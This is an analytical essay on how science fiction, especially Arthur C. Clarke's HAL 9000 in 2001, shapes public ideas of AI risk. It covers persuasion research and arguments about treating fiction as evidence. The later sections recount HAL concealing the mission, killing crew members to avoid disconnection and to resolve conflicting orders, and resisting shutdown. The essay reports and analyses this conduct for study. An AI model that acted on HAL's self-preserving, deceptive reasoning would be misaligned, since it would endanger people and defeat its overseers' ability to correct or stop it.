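# Science Fiction and Public Understanding of AI Risk: The Case of Arthur C. Clarke

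## The question, and who Arthur C. Clarke was

Novelists, playwrights and film-makers have told stories about dangerous thinking machines for about a century, and for most of that time no such machine existed. Now the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) say they may lose control of it, and people are discussing the old stories again. Some say that science fiction taught the public what to fear from AI, and they usually mean that it taught the wrong thing. Others hope that it could prepare the public for real dangers. Both are claims about cause and effect, and they are harder to establish than they sound.

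Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008) is a good test case. He and the film director Stanley Kubrick created HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and he spent much of his life trying to win public support for spaceflight.

### AI risk and alignment

AI risk is the possibility that AI systems cause serious harm, up to and including human extinction, because someone misuses them, because they fail, or because they pursue goals their makers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, groups the risks slightly differently, into malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic" risks such as lost jobs and weakened critical thinking. Using AI to write scam messages is an example of malicious use. The report classifies loss of control as a malfunction. In this scenario, the closest to a film plot, AI systems operate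 outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. *Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026), an article for the entertainment site Den of Geek, shows why this is hard with the example of a passenger who says, "Get me to the airport as quickly as possible." A human driver understands that the request does not cover stealing a car or cutting through a playground. A machine that takes the words literally may not, and it could cause harm without any malice. Probably nobody could list every forbidden shortcut in advance.

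The worry is also older than HAL. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that people should be quite sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". (The word "intend" hides some trouble of its own. A system could follow a person's instructions, preferences or real interests, and these can conflict.)

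AI risk is no longer a hypothetical subject, although the worst outcomes are still hypothetical. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a proof found with AI in November 2026, which settled what had been one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, called for a legal power to block the training of new models, and two founders of its rival OpenAI warned that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control".

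VandeHei and Allen also quote a skeptic of such appeals. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called the Anthropic plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow and startups cannot. But people outside the companies that sell AI are also concerned. When the UN (2026) released the first report of its scientific panel on AI in July, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

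A cinema-goer who came to fear a rogue computer in 1968, when *2001* opened, probably got the fear from the film or something like it, but someone with the same fear in 2026 may have got it from the news or from Bengio. A resemblance between public fears and what films depict is therefore weak evidence that the films caused the fears.

### Clarke's life in outline

Clarke grew up on a farm in Somerset, in the west of England, where he read American science fiction magazines and built telescopes out of cardboard tubes. In 1934 he joined the British Interplanetary Society, founded the year before to promote space exploration, which most people then regarded as fantasy. His father had died and the family could not pay for university, so in 1936 he moved to London and became a civil-service auditor. In his spare time he wrote the society's brochures. During the Second World War he served in the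 Royal Air Force as a radar instructor and technical officer. In October 1945 he published an article in the magazine *Wireless World* that proposed using satellites to relay radio signals.

After the war he finally went to university, and earned a degree in physics and mathematics from King's College London in 1948. He chaired the British Interplanetary Society in 1946–47 and again until 1953. SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke, Arthur C* gives 1950 as the start of his second term, while Uri's *Arthur C. Clarke*, a short biography from a NASA history office, gives 1951. By then he was writing for a living. His first book, *Interplanetary Flight* (1950), was nonfiction. His first novels came out a year later, and he published nearly 100 books in all. He moved to Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, in 1956, largely for the diving, and won UNESCO's Kalinga Prize for popularising science in the early 1960s.

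Kubrick approached Clarke in 1964, wanting to make a film with "a theme of mythic grandeur". They started from "The Sentinel", Clarke's short story about an alien object on the Moon, and worked for more than three years. According to SF Encyclopedia, Clarke wrote the novel of *2001* alone, from the script, after the film was finished. But in a foreword quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur C. Clarke, 90; scientific visionary*, Clarke said that the novel and screenplay developed side by side towards the end, "with feedback in both directions", and that he rewrote some passages after watching footage from the set. Clarke's account is more likely to be right, because he was there and Uri's version agrees with his. On either account, the film's HAL was a joint creation, so any effect it had on public opinion was not due to Clarke alone.

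The film appeared in the spring of 1968 and the novel a few months later. According to the publisher's summary of *Arthur C. Clarke* (Westfahl, 2018), the film's success made Clarke the most famous science fiction writer in the world. He appeared on American television with the newsreader Walter Cronkite during the Apollo Moon missions. He wrote three sequels and presented television series about unexplained phenomena. He died in Colombo at the age of 90.

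### Why he is a useful case

For most science fiction writers, we have only the fiction to study, but Clarke also wrote factual articles. SF Encyclopedia notes that his stories often turn particular ideas from those articles into fiction, so a reader can compare the two to see what the story added. If the articles persuaded readers and the stories did not, the credit belongs to popular science.

He also sometimes meant to persuade. In a message for his 90th birthday, Clarke described himself as, among other things, a "space promoter", though he wanted people to remember him as a writer. SF Encyclopedia calls his first two novels, *Prelude to Space* and *The Sands of Mars*, "works of optimistic propaganda for science". In *Sir Arthur C. Clarke*, an obituary in The Independent, the critic John Clute wrote that they read "almost like technical manuals" for the first steps into space, and that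 they helped shape the minds of the young rocket scientists who went on to create NASA. Clute's claim about the rocket scientists needs evidence, but he offers none, and readers wouldn't usually expect it in an obituary.

Historians can also check what Clarke told the public about spaceflight against what happened, and against what the public did. Nineteen years after the *Wireless World* article, a satellite of the kind he had described relayed the Tokyo Olympics to the United States, but his novel *A Fall of Moondust* (1961) relied on a theory of the Moon's surface that turned out to be wrong. It is harder to say whether any fiction about AI prepared people well or badly, because nobody yet knows how AI will turn out.

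The case also has weaknesses, most of which make fiction look more powerful than it usually is. Clarke was picked for his fame, and he is famous partly because some of his forecasts came true. *Sir Arthur C Clarke*, an admiring memorial biography, concedes that the influence of his writing has been documented "only anecdotally". Clarke was also an enthusiast, and a writer who can persuade people to build rockets cannot necessarily prepare them for a danger.

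### Three claims about what stories do

In this report, science fiction means any story, in print or on screen, built on technology or science that does not exist at the time of writing. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial servants rise against their masters, is an example. It introduced the word "robot". Clarke's satellite article also described technology that did not exist at the time, but it does not count because it was an engineering proposal with no story.

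People who credit or blame science fiction for public attitudes to AI tend to run three claims together. One is that fiction makes a danger **imaginable**, by letting people picture something they couldn't picture before. Rojas, for example, writes that talk of dangerous AI usually jumps straight to Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. Rojas prefers HAL, as a picture of a machine caught between conflicting orders. Neither film has to be a forecast to make a danger imaginable. Sarah Dillon, who helped to lead a Cambridge research programme on stories about AI, makes the same case in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, where she calls science fiction a vast body of "thought experiments".

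A second claim is that fiction leads people to **believe** a danger is likely. It is easy to slip, without noticing, from treating a film as a thought experiment to treating it as a prediction. *8 Hollywood films where AI is front and centre* (2026), an Associated Press list published by the South China Morning Post in July, describes its eight films as ones that "strikingly foretell" the consequences of AI. That wording presents the films as predictions and invites readers to expect the rest of the plot to happen too.

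Dillon's colleagues worry about this effect. "The big problem with AI in fiction is dystopia," says Beth Singler. According to the Cambridge article, people already have associations with new technologies when they arrive, and the technologies attract more attention than their abilities justify. The point about attention is dated, since AI can now do much more than when the Cambridge group began its work. Fiction could also have the opposite effect, because someone who knows rogue computers only from films may dismiss an engineer's sober warning as entertainment.

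The most ambitious claim is that fiction creates **public readiness**, the public's ability to recognise a technology when it arrives, judge its risks and support a workable response. Clarke made a similar claim to the US Congress in July 1975. He said he was sure that nobody would have reached the Moon without H. G. Wells, Jules Verne and the other writers who "made people think about it". By his account, stories had prepared the public to back an enormous project. He added with some pride that he knew several astronauts who had chosen the career after reading his books.

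Readiness in this sense concerns what ordinary people understand and will support. It is narrower than what AI researchers call societal resilience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for preparing and hardening a society's systems against AI failures and misuse, such as through incident reporting and faster repair of software flaws. Engineers and officials can do much of that work while the public pays no attention.

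None of these effects guarantees the next. Someone can picture HAL in detail and still think the idea is nonsense, or be convinced that AI will end in catastrophe and not know what to ask of a government. A story can even leave people less prepared, if it makes them watch for a robot with a gun when they should be watching for a program with a network connection. Evidence for one effect therefore doesn't by itself support a claim about another, but much of the popular case for science fiction uses it that way.

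### What could count as evidence

Clarke's own texts are the easiest evidence to obtain. People often credit *2001* with lessons that may not be there, so it is useful to check what readers could have found in the texts, although this doesn't show what they took away.

Researchers can study the audience more directly with surveys, asking people what they watch and what they think of AI, then checking whether the answers are related. If they are, the films may have shaped the opinions, or people with those opinions may have sought out the films. Surveying more people does not solve this problem of self-selection. Interviews can show how people use plots in their arguments, in their own words, though usually with only a few dozen participants. Comparisons between experts and the public can show where their views differ, but films, newspapers, or distrust of large companies might explain the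 difference.

Experiments avoid self-selection by randomly assigning people to see the story or something else, so any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the story. Experiments therefore provide the best available evidence on cause. But a typical experiment involves one story and a questionnaire soon afterwards, while the popular claim is about decades of films.

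Politicians, campaigners and scientists sometimes name the story that moved them. According to the memorial biography, one of Clarke's short stories inspired Tim Berners-Lee to invent the World Wide Web. Such testimony can show that a story reached an influential person, but not that the Web would not have been invented without it. People who tell these anecdotes, including Clarke, also often have reasons to like them.

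Readiness is the hardest of the three to study because it shows only when the technology arrives. Researchers can use questionnaires to record what people imagine and expect, but at best they can only guess from the answers how people will behave. They therefore have to rely mainly on history. Nuclear weapons, computer hacking, genetic engineering and pandemics all appeared in fiction before or alongside the real thing. But nobody can rerun the twentieth century without the novels, so judging whether a story helped produce the public response that followed it depends on how plausible the connection is, which requires some account of how stories change minds.

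## Theories of how a story changes what people think

Anyone who says that *The Terminator* changed public opinion about AI needs to explain how a film could do that. Researchers have proposed several explanations, mostly from psychology, media studies and sociology, but they disagree about how a frightening story would affect its audience.

### Getting lost in a story

The best-tested account deals with one reader and one story. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) compares a reader to a traveller who leaves home, loses sight of parts of it, and comes back slightly changed. The paper calls this absorption "narrative transportation", a state in which the reader's attention, mental images and feelings all focus on the events of the story. An absorbed reader may not notice someone entering the room or, more importantly, that the story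 contradicts things the reader knows, and is less inclined to stop and argue. The events also feel a little like personal experience, and the reader comes to care about the characters. Afterwards, the reader's beliefs should have moved towards whatever the story implies, even if no character states it.

Green and Brock measured absorption with a 15-item questionnaire. In their first three experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The more absorbed students thought such stabbings were more common. They also wanted tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, although that difference was reliable only when Green and Brock pooled the three experiments. In one experiment, students circled any passage that seemed false, and the more absorbed readers circled fewer. Labelling the story as a newspaper report,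 a short story or, in one version, a doctor's dream made almost no difference to students' beliefs.

So far this is only a correlation. Perhaps people who already think shopping centres are dangerous find the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students who had stated their beliefs weeks earlier, and found no sign of it. Their fourth experiment was a stronger test, using a story about a starving boy and his dog on an iceberg who refuse to eat each other. Some students read it normally, while others had to hunt for words too hard for a fourth-grader, which made them less absorbed. On a seven-point scale of belief in loyalty and friendship, the normal readers averaged 4.86 and the word-hunters 4.65. Students who had read an unrelated story, or none, averaged 4.50. The two groups of readers differed by a modest amount, about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of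 how widely individual answers spread). The result is also a little fragile, because the word-hunters remembered slightly less of the story, and the difference was no longer statistically significant on one of two checks that allowed for this.

Later research has mostly supported the theory, but some findings don't fit its picture of the reader as a traveller who leaves the real world behind. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a review, cites a pooled analysis of 76 articles in which more absorbed people held views closer to the story's. It also cites work in which more absorbed viewers thought more about themselves and the real world. Absorbed viewers can also argue with a character while accepting the story as a whole. Absorption doesn't seem to explain how people pick up factual errors from stories. Readers of a story that gave St Petersburg as the capital of Russia repeated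 the mistake in a later quiz, despite a warning, but in related experiments absorbed readers were no more prone to such errors than other readers.

Two of the review's findings matter especially for AI. First, readers tend to accept general claims from fiction but not the particulars. A viewer of *2001* may conclude that a computer in charge of a spaceship would be dangerous, without concluding that HAL was real. Second, when researchers pooled studies that followed people for longer, stories changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour more than non-narrative messages did, but they had no reliable long-term advantage in changing beliefs, the category that includes what people expect AI to do.

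### Years of similar stories

The usual complaint about science fiction is about decades of films, so evidence from a nine-page story about a murder can't settle it. Cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner developed in the 1970s, fits the complaint better. Gerbner looked at American television as a whole and argued that if the same picture of the world recurs in programme after programme, people who watch a great deal should gradually come to share it, whichever programmes they choose. The best-known result is the "mean world" effect, in which heavy viewers tended to overestimate how much violence there was.

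Television no longer offers one picture of the world, if it ever did, and later researchers have studied particular genres. *A Narrative Perspective on Genre-Specific Cultivation* (Bilandzic and Busselle, 2012) starts from the idea that each genre has its own typical plots, characters and morals, which its regular viewers absorb. On this account, if intelligent machines in science fiction keep turning on their makers, heavy viewers of the genre should be more likely to expect the same of real machines than light viewers of similar age, education and politics.

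The prediction depends on what the genre teaches, which isn't always obvious. Green and Appel mention a 2008 study by Appel in which people who watched more crime fiction believed more strongly that the world is just. Crime fiction is full of murders, but the culprit usually gets caught. Similarly, watching many films in which a machine rebels and the hero shuts it down might teach people that someone will always shut it down. This is only an analogy and deserves little weight, but it shows that predicting whether dark films make people afraid requires looking at how the films end.

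Studies of individual genres have also had mixed results. Bilandzic and Rössler (2004) reviewed research on crime shows, soap operas and talk shows in *Life according to television*. They found that effects differed by genre, and some did not fit the basic rule that more viewing has more effect. Absorption may be part of the reason. In an earlier test by Bilandzic and Busselle, described by Green and Appel, viewers who were rarely drawn into stories did not seem to take on a genre's attitudes, while those above a certain threshold did. On this view, cultivation is partly transportation repeated many times. Surveys of science fiction viewers have begun to test the two ideas together, though self-selection is a problem for these surveys too.

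### What comes to mind first

A film might also affect judgement without persuading anyone. In the early 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called availability. They asked people whether K appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. Most people said the first, because it is easier to think of "kitchen" than of "acknowledge". In the texts Tversky and Kahneman relied on, K was more common as the third letter.

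A film can make a disaster seem more likely by making it easy to picture. Someone who is asked how likely AI is to turn against people may think at once of the Terminator's red eyes, and the event feels likely because the image comes to mind so easily. This can happen even if the film has no message and the viewer was not absorbed in it or did not like it. The effect should be strongest soon after a reminder, such as a sequel or a news article illustrated with a metal skull, and weakest when people stop to think. There is some support for the last point. L. J. Shrum, whose work Green and Appel cite, found that cultivation effects are more likely when people answer off the cuff than when a researcher encourages them to think carefully. Quick answers to opinion polls may therefore record fears that people would drop after a minute's thought.

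Availability also predicts that films matter most when people have no examples from their own experience. In a 2003 paper, Rick Busselle and Shrum reported that people asked to recall a murder trial tended to think of one from the media, while people asked to recall a road accident tended to think of one from their own lives. In 1968 few cinema-goers had ever used a computer, so they had little besides HAL to draw on. People who now talk to a chatbot every day have other examples, most of them mundane. If availability is the main process, the old films should be having less and less influence on what people expect from AI.

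### Something to talk with

For *Talking Politics* (1992), the sociologist William Gamson and his colleagues recorded 188 working people, in 37 small groups, discussing issues such as nuclear power and affirmative action. The participants built their arguments partly from media material, but also from their own experience and common sense sayings.

On this account, a film is a resource for conversation. It gives people a shared reference and often a narrative template, a familiar plot they can reuse to describe a possible future. The evidence should appear in how people on both sides of an argument talk. One person says that a new military system sounds like Skynet, and another replies that it is nothing like Skynet. Both use the film but hold opposite opinions, so counting mentions of *The Terminator* does not measure how many people fear robots.

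Gamson's account is hard to disprove as a theory of influence. People may cite a film to illustrate an opinion they would hold without it. But a template may also limit what people can easily discuss. If the only plot everyone knows is the machine uprising, it takes much more explaining to raise the danger of an AI that has no hostile intent but follows badly chosen instructions.

### How a frightening film can sell a machine

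David Kirby, who studies how scientists and film-makers work together, gives a reason to doubt that frightening films produce frightened people. In the Walker Art Center's *Too Much Truth*, he writes that some scientists advise on films to make audiences want a technology that does not exist yet. He calls such a device a "diegetic prototype", meaning a prototype that exists inside the world of the story. The audience sees people using it as an ordinary object and comes away thinking that it is needed, harmless and possible. Kirby compares this to product placement, except that nobody can buy the product, so the only way to get it is to support its development.

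Kirby (2010), in *The Future Is Now*, argues that a prototype can create excitement about a new technology even when its depiction is frightening or ambivalent. His examples include *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film about virtual reality that helped advance the technology. The machine in the film is dangerous, but it works and looks marvellous. *Minority Report* (2002) is a more complicated case, because viewers could easily want its gesture-controlled computers while dreading its predictive policing. Glenhaber and Sridharan (2025), in *Precog visions*, followed both technologies, along with the film's targeted advertising, through later coverage in the technology press.

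Cultivation theory predicts that years of dark films about AI will leave heavy viewers more fearful than light viewers, while Kirby's theory suggests that the same films could make heavy viewers keener to see AI built. Both effects could occur in one person, who might think intelligent machines are dangerous and still want to own one. Researchers who ask only whether people feel "positive" or "negative" about AI would miss this, and might conclude that films have no effect when two effects cancel out. They need to ask separately what people think is possible, what they think is likely, and what they would support.

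Kirby's argument is vulnerable to hindsight, because it is easy to remember the film gadgets that engineers later built and forget the ones they didn't, such as flying cars. Film-makers also borrow ideas from laboratories, so engineers may have built a device even if it had never appeared in a film.

None of these accounts explains very well how a story would leave the public *readier*, which was Clarke's claim to Congress. An older theory of Albert Bandura's, which Green and Appel also cover, comes closest. He proposed that people learn what to do by watching others, including fictional characters, and seeing how it turns out for them. Characters who start out resistant and then change are often the most effective models. In one study of African Americans, a story about a woman who overcame her doubts about the COVID-19 vaccine worked better than one about a woman who had favoured it from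 the start. To prepare the public for AI in this way, a film would have to show someone doing something viewers could copy, rather than shooting a robot.

### The objection to fictional evidence

The theories describe how stories affect people but don't address whether they should. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who warned about superhuman machines long before the AI companies did, thinks stories mostly shouldn't. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first response was about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

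He thinks people treat a film like *Terminator 2* as something like a historical case, as if its nuclear war had happened on another planet. He doesn't accuse them of believing it, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the war in the film. "The movie is not believed, but it is cognitively available," he writes, applying Tversky and Kahneman's idea of availability to fiction.

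A film is a bad historical case because its makers chose the events to entertain. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying that there are no films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an extinction might be far more probable than a war in which heroes beat the robots, but it would not entertain an audience. A storyteller also has to commit to one version of events to keep the reader, whereas a forecaster can say "I don't know" or give three possibilities with a probability for each.

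In his most technical argument, Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. The future could go in an enormous number of ways, so a scenario as detailed as *The Matrix* might need about 100 bits of evidence to reach even odds. With 98 bits, its odds would already be one to four. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to narrow countless possibilities to a few that deserve attention. Someone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" has skipped that step and doesn't notice, because the question sounds modest.

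Yudkowsky's argument against treating fiction as evidence seems logically right. Something is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely to occur when the claim is true than when it is false. Hollywood would have made *The Terminator* whether or not real AI was going to be dangerous, so the film is not evidence either way. For the same reason, people should not dismiss a risk because it sounds like a film. Authors who know the subject are an exception, and Yudkowsky allows that an author's choice may carry some weight if it reflects the author's real forecast. Clarke's fictional rockets deserved some credit on those grounds, but so did his articles about rockets, which did not have to serve a plot.

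The essay is weaker as psychology. Yudkowsky relies on his own conversations and on research into "priming", the idea that a brief glimpse of a word can shift a person's judgement. Much of that research has since failed to replicate. His claim that films distort people's estimates of AI risk may still be true, but it needs to be tested with the sort of experiment that Green and Brock ran.

The main reply came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on the same forum. In *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight*, Dai (2010) accepts that fiction is poor evidence but says it can provide insight, chiefly by suggesting a hypothesis that the reader had never considered and should not have ruled out. This is useful because people, unlike perfect reasoners, do not think of every hypothesis themselves. Dai credits a piece of fiction from 1992 with ideas that greatly influenced his life. Sarah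 Dillon makes much the same case for science fiction as thought experiments.

One reader objected that in a sane world such ideas would come from serious analysis. He contrasted *The Terminator* with the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that destroys everything to make more paperclips. His point about quality is fair, but the paperclip maximizer is also a very short story. Another essay from the forum, *Learning from counterfactuals* (2020), adds that readers' emotional reactions to fictional events are real. A viewer who pities a robot on screen has learned something about how they might treat a real machine that begged for its life.

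### Unlikely stories and likely outcomes

Some invented numbers help to show how Yudkowsky and Dai can both be right. Suppose a film's plot has five steps. A company builds a very capable AI, puts it in charge of something vital and gives it orders that conflict. The AI then deceives the people around it, and they fail to stop it in time. Give each step an 80% chance, on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened. The chance of the first two together is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The chance of all five is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times:

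0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Every step was likely, and yet the story as a whole has only a 33% chance. Each further detail can only lower it.

People often judge an event more likely when it is combined with a plausible cause. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that there would be both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together cannot be more probable than one of them alone. The invasion made a better story by supplying a reason for the break, and films supply many reasons of this kind.

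Suppose there are forty different stories in which people lose control of AI, each with a 1% chance of coming true, and at most one of them can. The probabilities then add up to a 40% chance that one of the forty happens. A sceptic who called every story far-fetched would be right about at least thirty-nine of them, but badly wrong to conclude that loss of control was far-fetched. Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future* makes a similar case, that "the whole spread" of predictions is useful rather than any single one.

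Adding the chances together works only if no two of the stories could come true together. If several could, the chance that at least one comes true would be lower than 40%, and if all forty would come true together or not at all, it would be just 1%. Film-makers copy one another, so forty films about a robot uprising may all tell the same story. Someone also has to estimate the 1% from what is known about real AI systems and the people who run them, because the films can't provide it.

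## What Clarke's fiction says about dangerous machines

Commentators now often treat HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship *Discovery* in *2001*, as an example of what can go wrong when people give a machine conflicting instructions. Clarke explains HAL's behavior this way in his novel and its sequel, but Kubrick left the explanation out of the film, which is probably the version most people know.

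### How HAL fails

*Discovery* carries five astronauts to Jupiter in the film and to Saturn in the novel. David Bowman and Frank Poole are awake, while the other three hibernate until the ship arrives. HAL manages life support, navigation and the hibernation chambers, and it talks with the crew in fluent English. Nobody has ever known it to make a mistake. Unlike Bowman and Poole, it knows that the mission's real purpose is to look for the aliens who left an object on the Moon.

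In Clarke's *2001*, the trouble starts with a small fault report, in which HAL predicts that the AE-35 unit, which keeps the ship's antenna pointed at Earth, will fail within three days. One of the astronauts goes outside and swaps the unit for a spare, but Bowman finds no fault in the old one, even when he tests it at double load.

Mission Control then puts the problem to computers of the same model on Earth (one in the film, two in the novel), and they conclude that HAL made the error. If machines of the same design don't share HAL's mistake, something about HAL's situation must help explain it. In the film, HAL blames human error. In the novel, Bowman tactfully asks whether something is bothering it, and HAL replies, "I am incapable of making an error."

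From here the two versions differ. In the film, the astronauts make their own plan. They shut themselves in a pod, a small one-man spacecraft, where they think HAL can't hear them. They agree to put the old unit back and to disconnect HAL if the unit keeps working, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

In the novel, Bowman and Poole discuss Mission Control's doubts in front of HAL, because it is a colleague and they don't want to embarrass it. HAL then predicts a second failure, and the chief programmer on Earth starts reading out instructions for disconnecting it. The antenna swings away partway through the message and cuts it off. HAL points out that it had predicted this. Bowman and Poole decide that HAL was right, and Bowman apologises to it.

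When Poole goes outside again to work on the antenna, HAL uses a pod to kill him. In the novel, astronauts hand control of the pod to HAL before they climb out, as a standard safety precaution. In the film, Bowman takes another pod to recover the body. While he is away, HAL switches off the life support of the three sleeping astronauts, and when Bowman returns, HAL refuses to let him in.

In the novel, Bowman stays aboard and tries to wake the hibernating crew. According to LitCharts' study guide *2001*, he asks for manual control of their chambers, and HAL refuses, citing a subroutine. HAL gives in when Bowman threatens to disconnect it, but then opens the airlocks, letting the air out of the ship. The hibernating crew die, and Bowman barely reaches an emergency shelter.

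In both the novel and the film, Bowman removes HAL's memory piece by piece, leaving the basic functions that keep the ship running. The film's HAL pleads with him, says it is afraid, and ends by singing "Daisy Bell", a song that a computer at Bell Labs had performed in 1961.

Until the first death, the humans behave fairly sensibly. They test the part, ask for a second opinion, carry spares and consider switching the computer off. But the computer controls the doors, the air and the link to Earth, so they can't easily switch it off once it objects.

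### Why it happens, in three versions

Nobody in the film explains HAL's behaviour. Shortly before the fault report, HAL tells Bowman that it can't stop suspecting "some extremely odd things about this mission", and Bowman guesses that HAL is working on a psychological report about the crew. Later, with Bowman locked outside, HAL tells him that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. This partly explains the killings, but not the mistaken fault report.

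Kubrick agreed with computer scientists who thought that a highly intelligent machine that learned from experience would inevitably develop emotions such as fear and envy. He reasoned that such a machine could also have a nervous breakdown, and he believed HAL had one. On this view, the danger comes from intelligence itself, and better instructions might not have prevented HAL's breakdown.

He and Clarke had tried other ideas first. In the earliest draft, the computer is a robot called Socrates. As a demonstration, its designer orders it to cut off the oxygen to two hibernating men. It refuses because Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to harm a human. In a later draft, a computer called Athena won't let Bowman leave to retrieve a drifting antenna, because a rule forbids leaving the ship unattended. While he reprograms it, the antenna drifts further away. Of these machines,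 Athena is the most like the literal-minded driver in the airport example, because it applies a reasonable rule in a case its makers hadn't thought of.

An early screenplay also explicitly explained HAL's behavior. In a passage Rojas quotes, Mission Control blames an "incompatible conflict" between the computer's truth programming and its instructions to lie. Kubrick didn't use this explanation, but Clarke kept the idea for the novel. There, HAL's basic purpose is to give people accurate and complete information, but it has orders to hide the mission's purpose from the two people it talks to every day. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, quotes the central passage, in which Clarke says HAL was aware only of "the conflict between truth, and concealment of truth". HAL had begun to make mistakes but, like a neurotic who can't see his own symptoms, would have denied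 it.

The conflict explains HAL's errors but doesn't fully explain the murders. LitCharts reads the novel as suggesting that HAL might have coped with the strain if nobody had threatened to disconnect it. HAL has never slept, so it doesn't know that a mind can be switched off and wake up again, and it takes disconnection to mean death. In a scene that LitCharts also describes, Bowman, gasping for air, remembers a ship designer's remark that fail-safe systems can't protect against "deliberate malice". But the narrator has already shown that HAL feels no malice and is frightened and trying to finish its mission.

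In *2010*, the 1982 sequel, Clarke turned this into a formal diagnosis. HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, restarts the computer and works out what happened. HAL was built to process information "without distortion or concealment", but officials then ordered it to keep the alien object secret for reasons of national security. If the crew died, HAL could obey both requirements, because there would be nobody left to lie to. Clarke calls the condition a "Hofstadter-Moebius loop", an invented term. In this account the killings look like the solution to a logical problem, and less like panic than they do in the first novel.

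The sequel also presents honesty as a remedy of sorts. The human crew must abandon *Discovery* to destruction with HAL still on board, and they need its help to escape. Chandra tells HAL the truth, and it cooperates. The scene is moving and makes the earlier secrecy look even more foolish, but it offers little reassurance, because HAL responds well to honesty only because Clarke chose to write it that way.

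### What the film alone could teach

Viewers who saw only the film in 1968 had to work out for themselves why HAL failed. As Bowman finishes disconnecting HAL, a recorded message from Earth reveals the true purpose of the voyage and that HAL was the only one on board who knew it during the flight. An attentive viewer could connect this with HAL's earlier remark about odd things and suspect that the secret had something to do with the breakdown.

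But other conclusions fit the film just as well. A viewer could decide that very clever machines go mad, as Kubrick thought, or that HAL was too proud to admit a mistake, or that it killed in self-defence after learning that two men planned to switch it off. *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (2001), an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, treats HAL as an example of 1950s and 1960s fears about room-sized computers that made no allowance for human weakness. A careful viewer could reach any of these readings because Kubrick made an ambiguous film, and Rojas has to use the screenplay to show that HAL's orders caused the trouble.

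The novel had sold three million copies by 1992, so many people read Clarke's explanation. Even so, surveys of who has seen *2001* can't show who knows about the conflicting orders. A researcher who found that viewers of the film were more worried about AI would still have to ask what worried them.

Whatever caused HAL to fail, the film shows that a machine with an excellent record can be wrong, that it can be polite and deadly at the same time, and that it can find out about a plan to switch it off. Dennett also points to HAL's declaration that it is enthusiastic about the mission and wants to help. He thinks the line hovers between sincerity and a desperate ploy. Neither Bowman nor the audience can tell which it is, so HAL's own assurances can't help anyone decide whether to trust it, and this is a good lesson about AI.

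### A brain that nobody designed in detail

One passage in the novel has aged well. Clarke writes that in the 1980s the scientists Minsky and Good showed how a learning program could generate neural networks automatically. Engineers could then grow artificial brains by a process much like the development of a human brain. In any given case "the precise details would ...", and even if they were known, they would be millions of times too complex for a person to understand.

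This is roughly how companies make AI systems now. A neural network is a very large set of simple calculations linked together, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the strength of the links until the network gives good answers. Engineers write the training program, but they don't write the rules that the finished network follows. They can inspect every number in the network and still not know why it gave a certain answer, although researchers have made some progress in finding out. Clarke has HAL learn English during the "fleeting weeks" of an electronic childhood, a reasonable guess at how long training can take.

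Clarke doesn't treat the passage as a warning. He writes that it "did not matter" that nobody would know how to construct such a mind by design, and he praises the speed and reliability of the result. He never connects the mystery of HAL's workings with its breakdown. When HAL fails, the narrator looks into its mind and tells the reader what is wrong, which HAL's engineers could not have done.

Expert readers paid the passage little attention either. In his essay, first published in a 1997 collection about HAL, Dennett supposes that many programmers hand-coded part of HAL's knowledge of human life. He quotes the line about the electronic childhood, from the same chapter as the passage on growing brains, but he thinks the years of hand-coding needed to reach that stage would make the method impractical. Dr. Dobb's did pick out the passage in 2001, when the idea had been in print for more than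 thirty years, and remarked that neural networks had not attracted a wide following in the software business. The idea seems to have become a striking warning only after engineers had built such systems and readers already knew what to look for.

### What the scientific advisers contributed

Clarke took the names in that passage from real people. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the film's main adviser on AI. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, had worked with Alan Turing to break German codes during the Second World War. Kubrick consulted Good about supercomputers because of his articles on machine intelligence.

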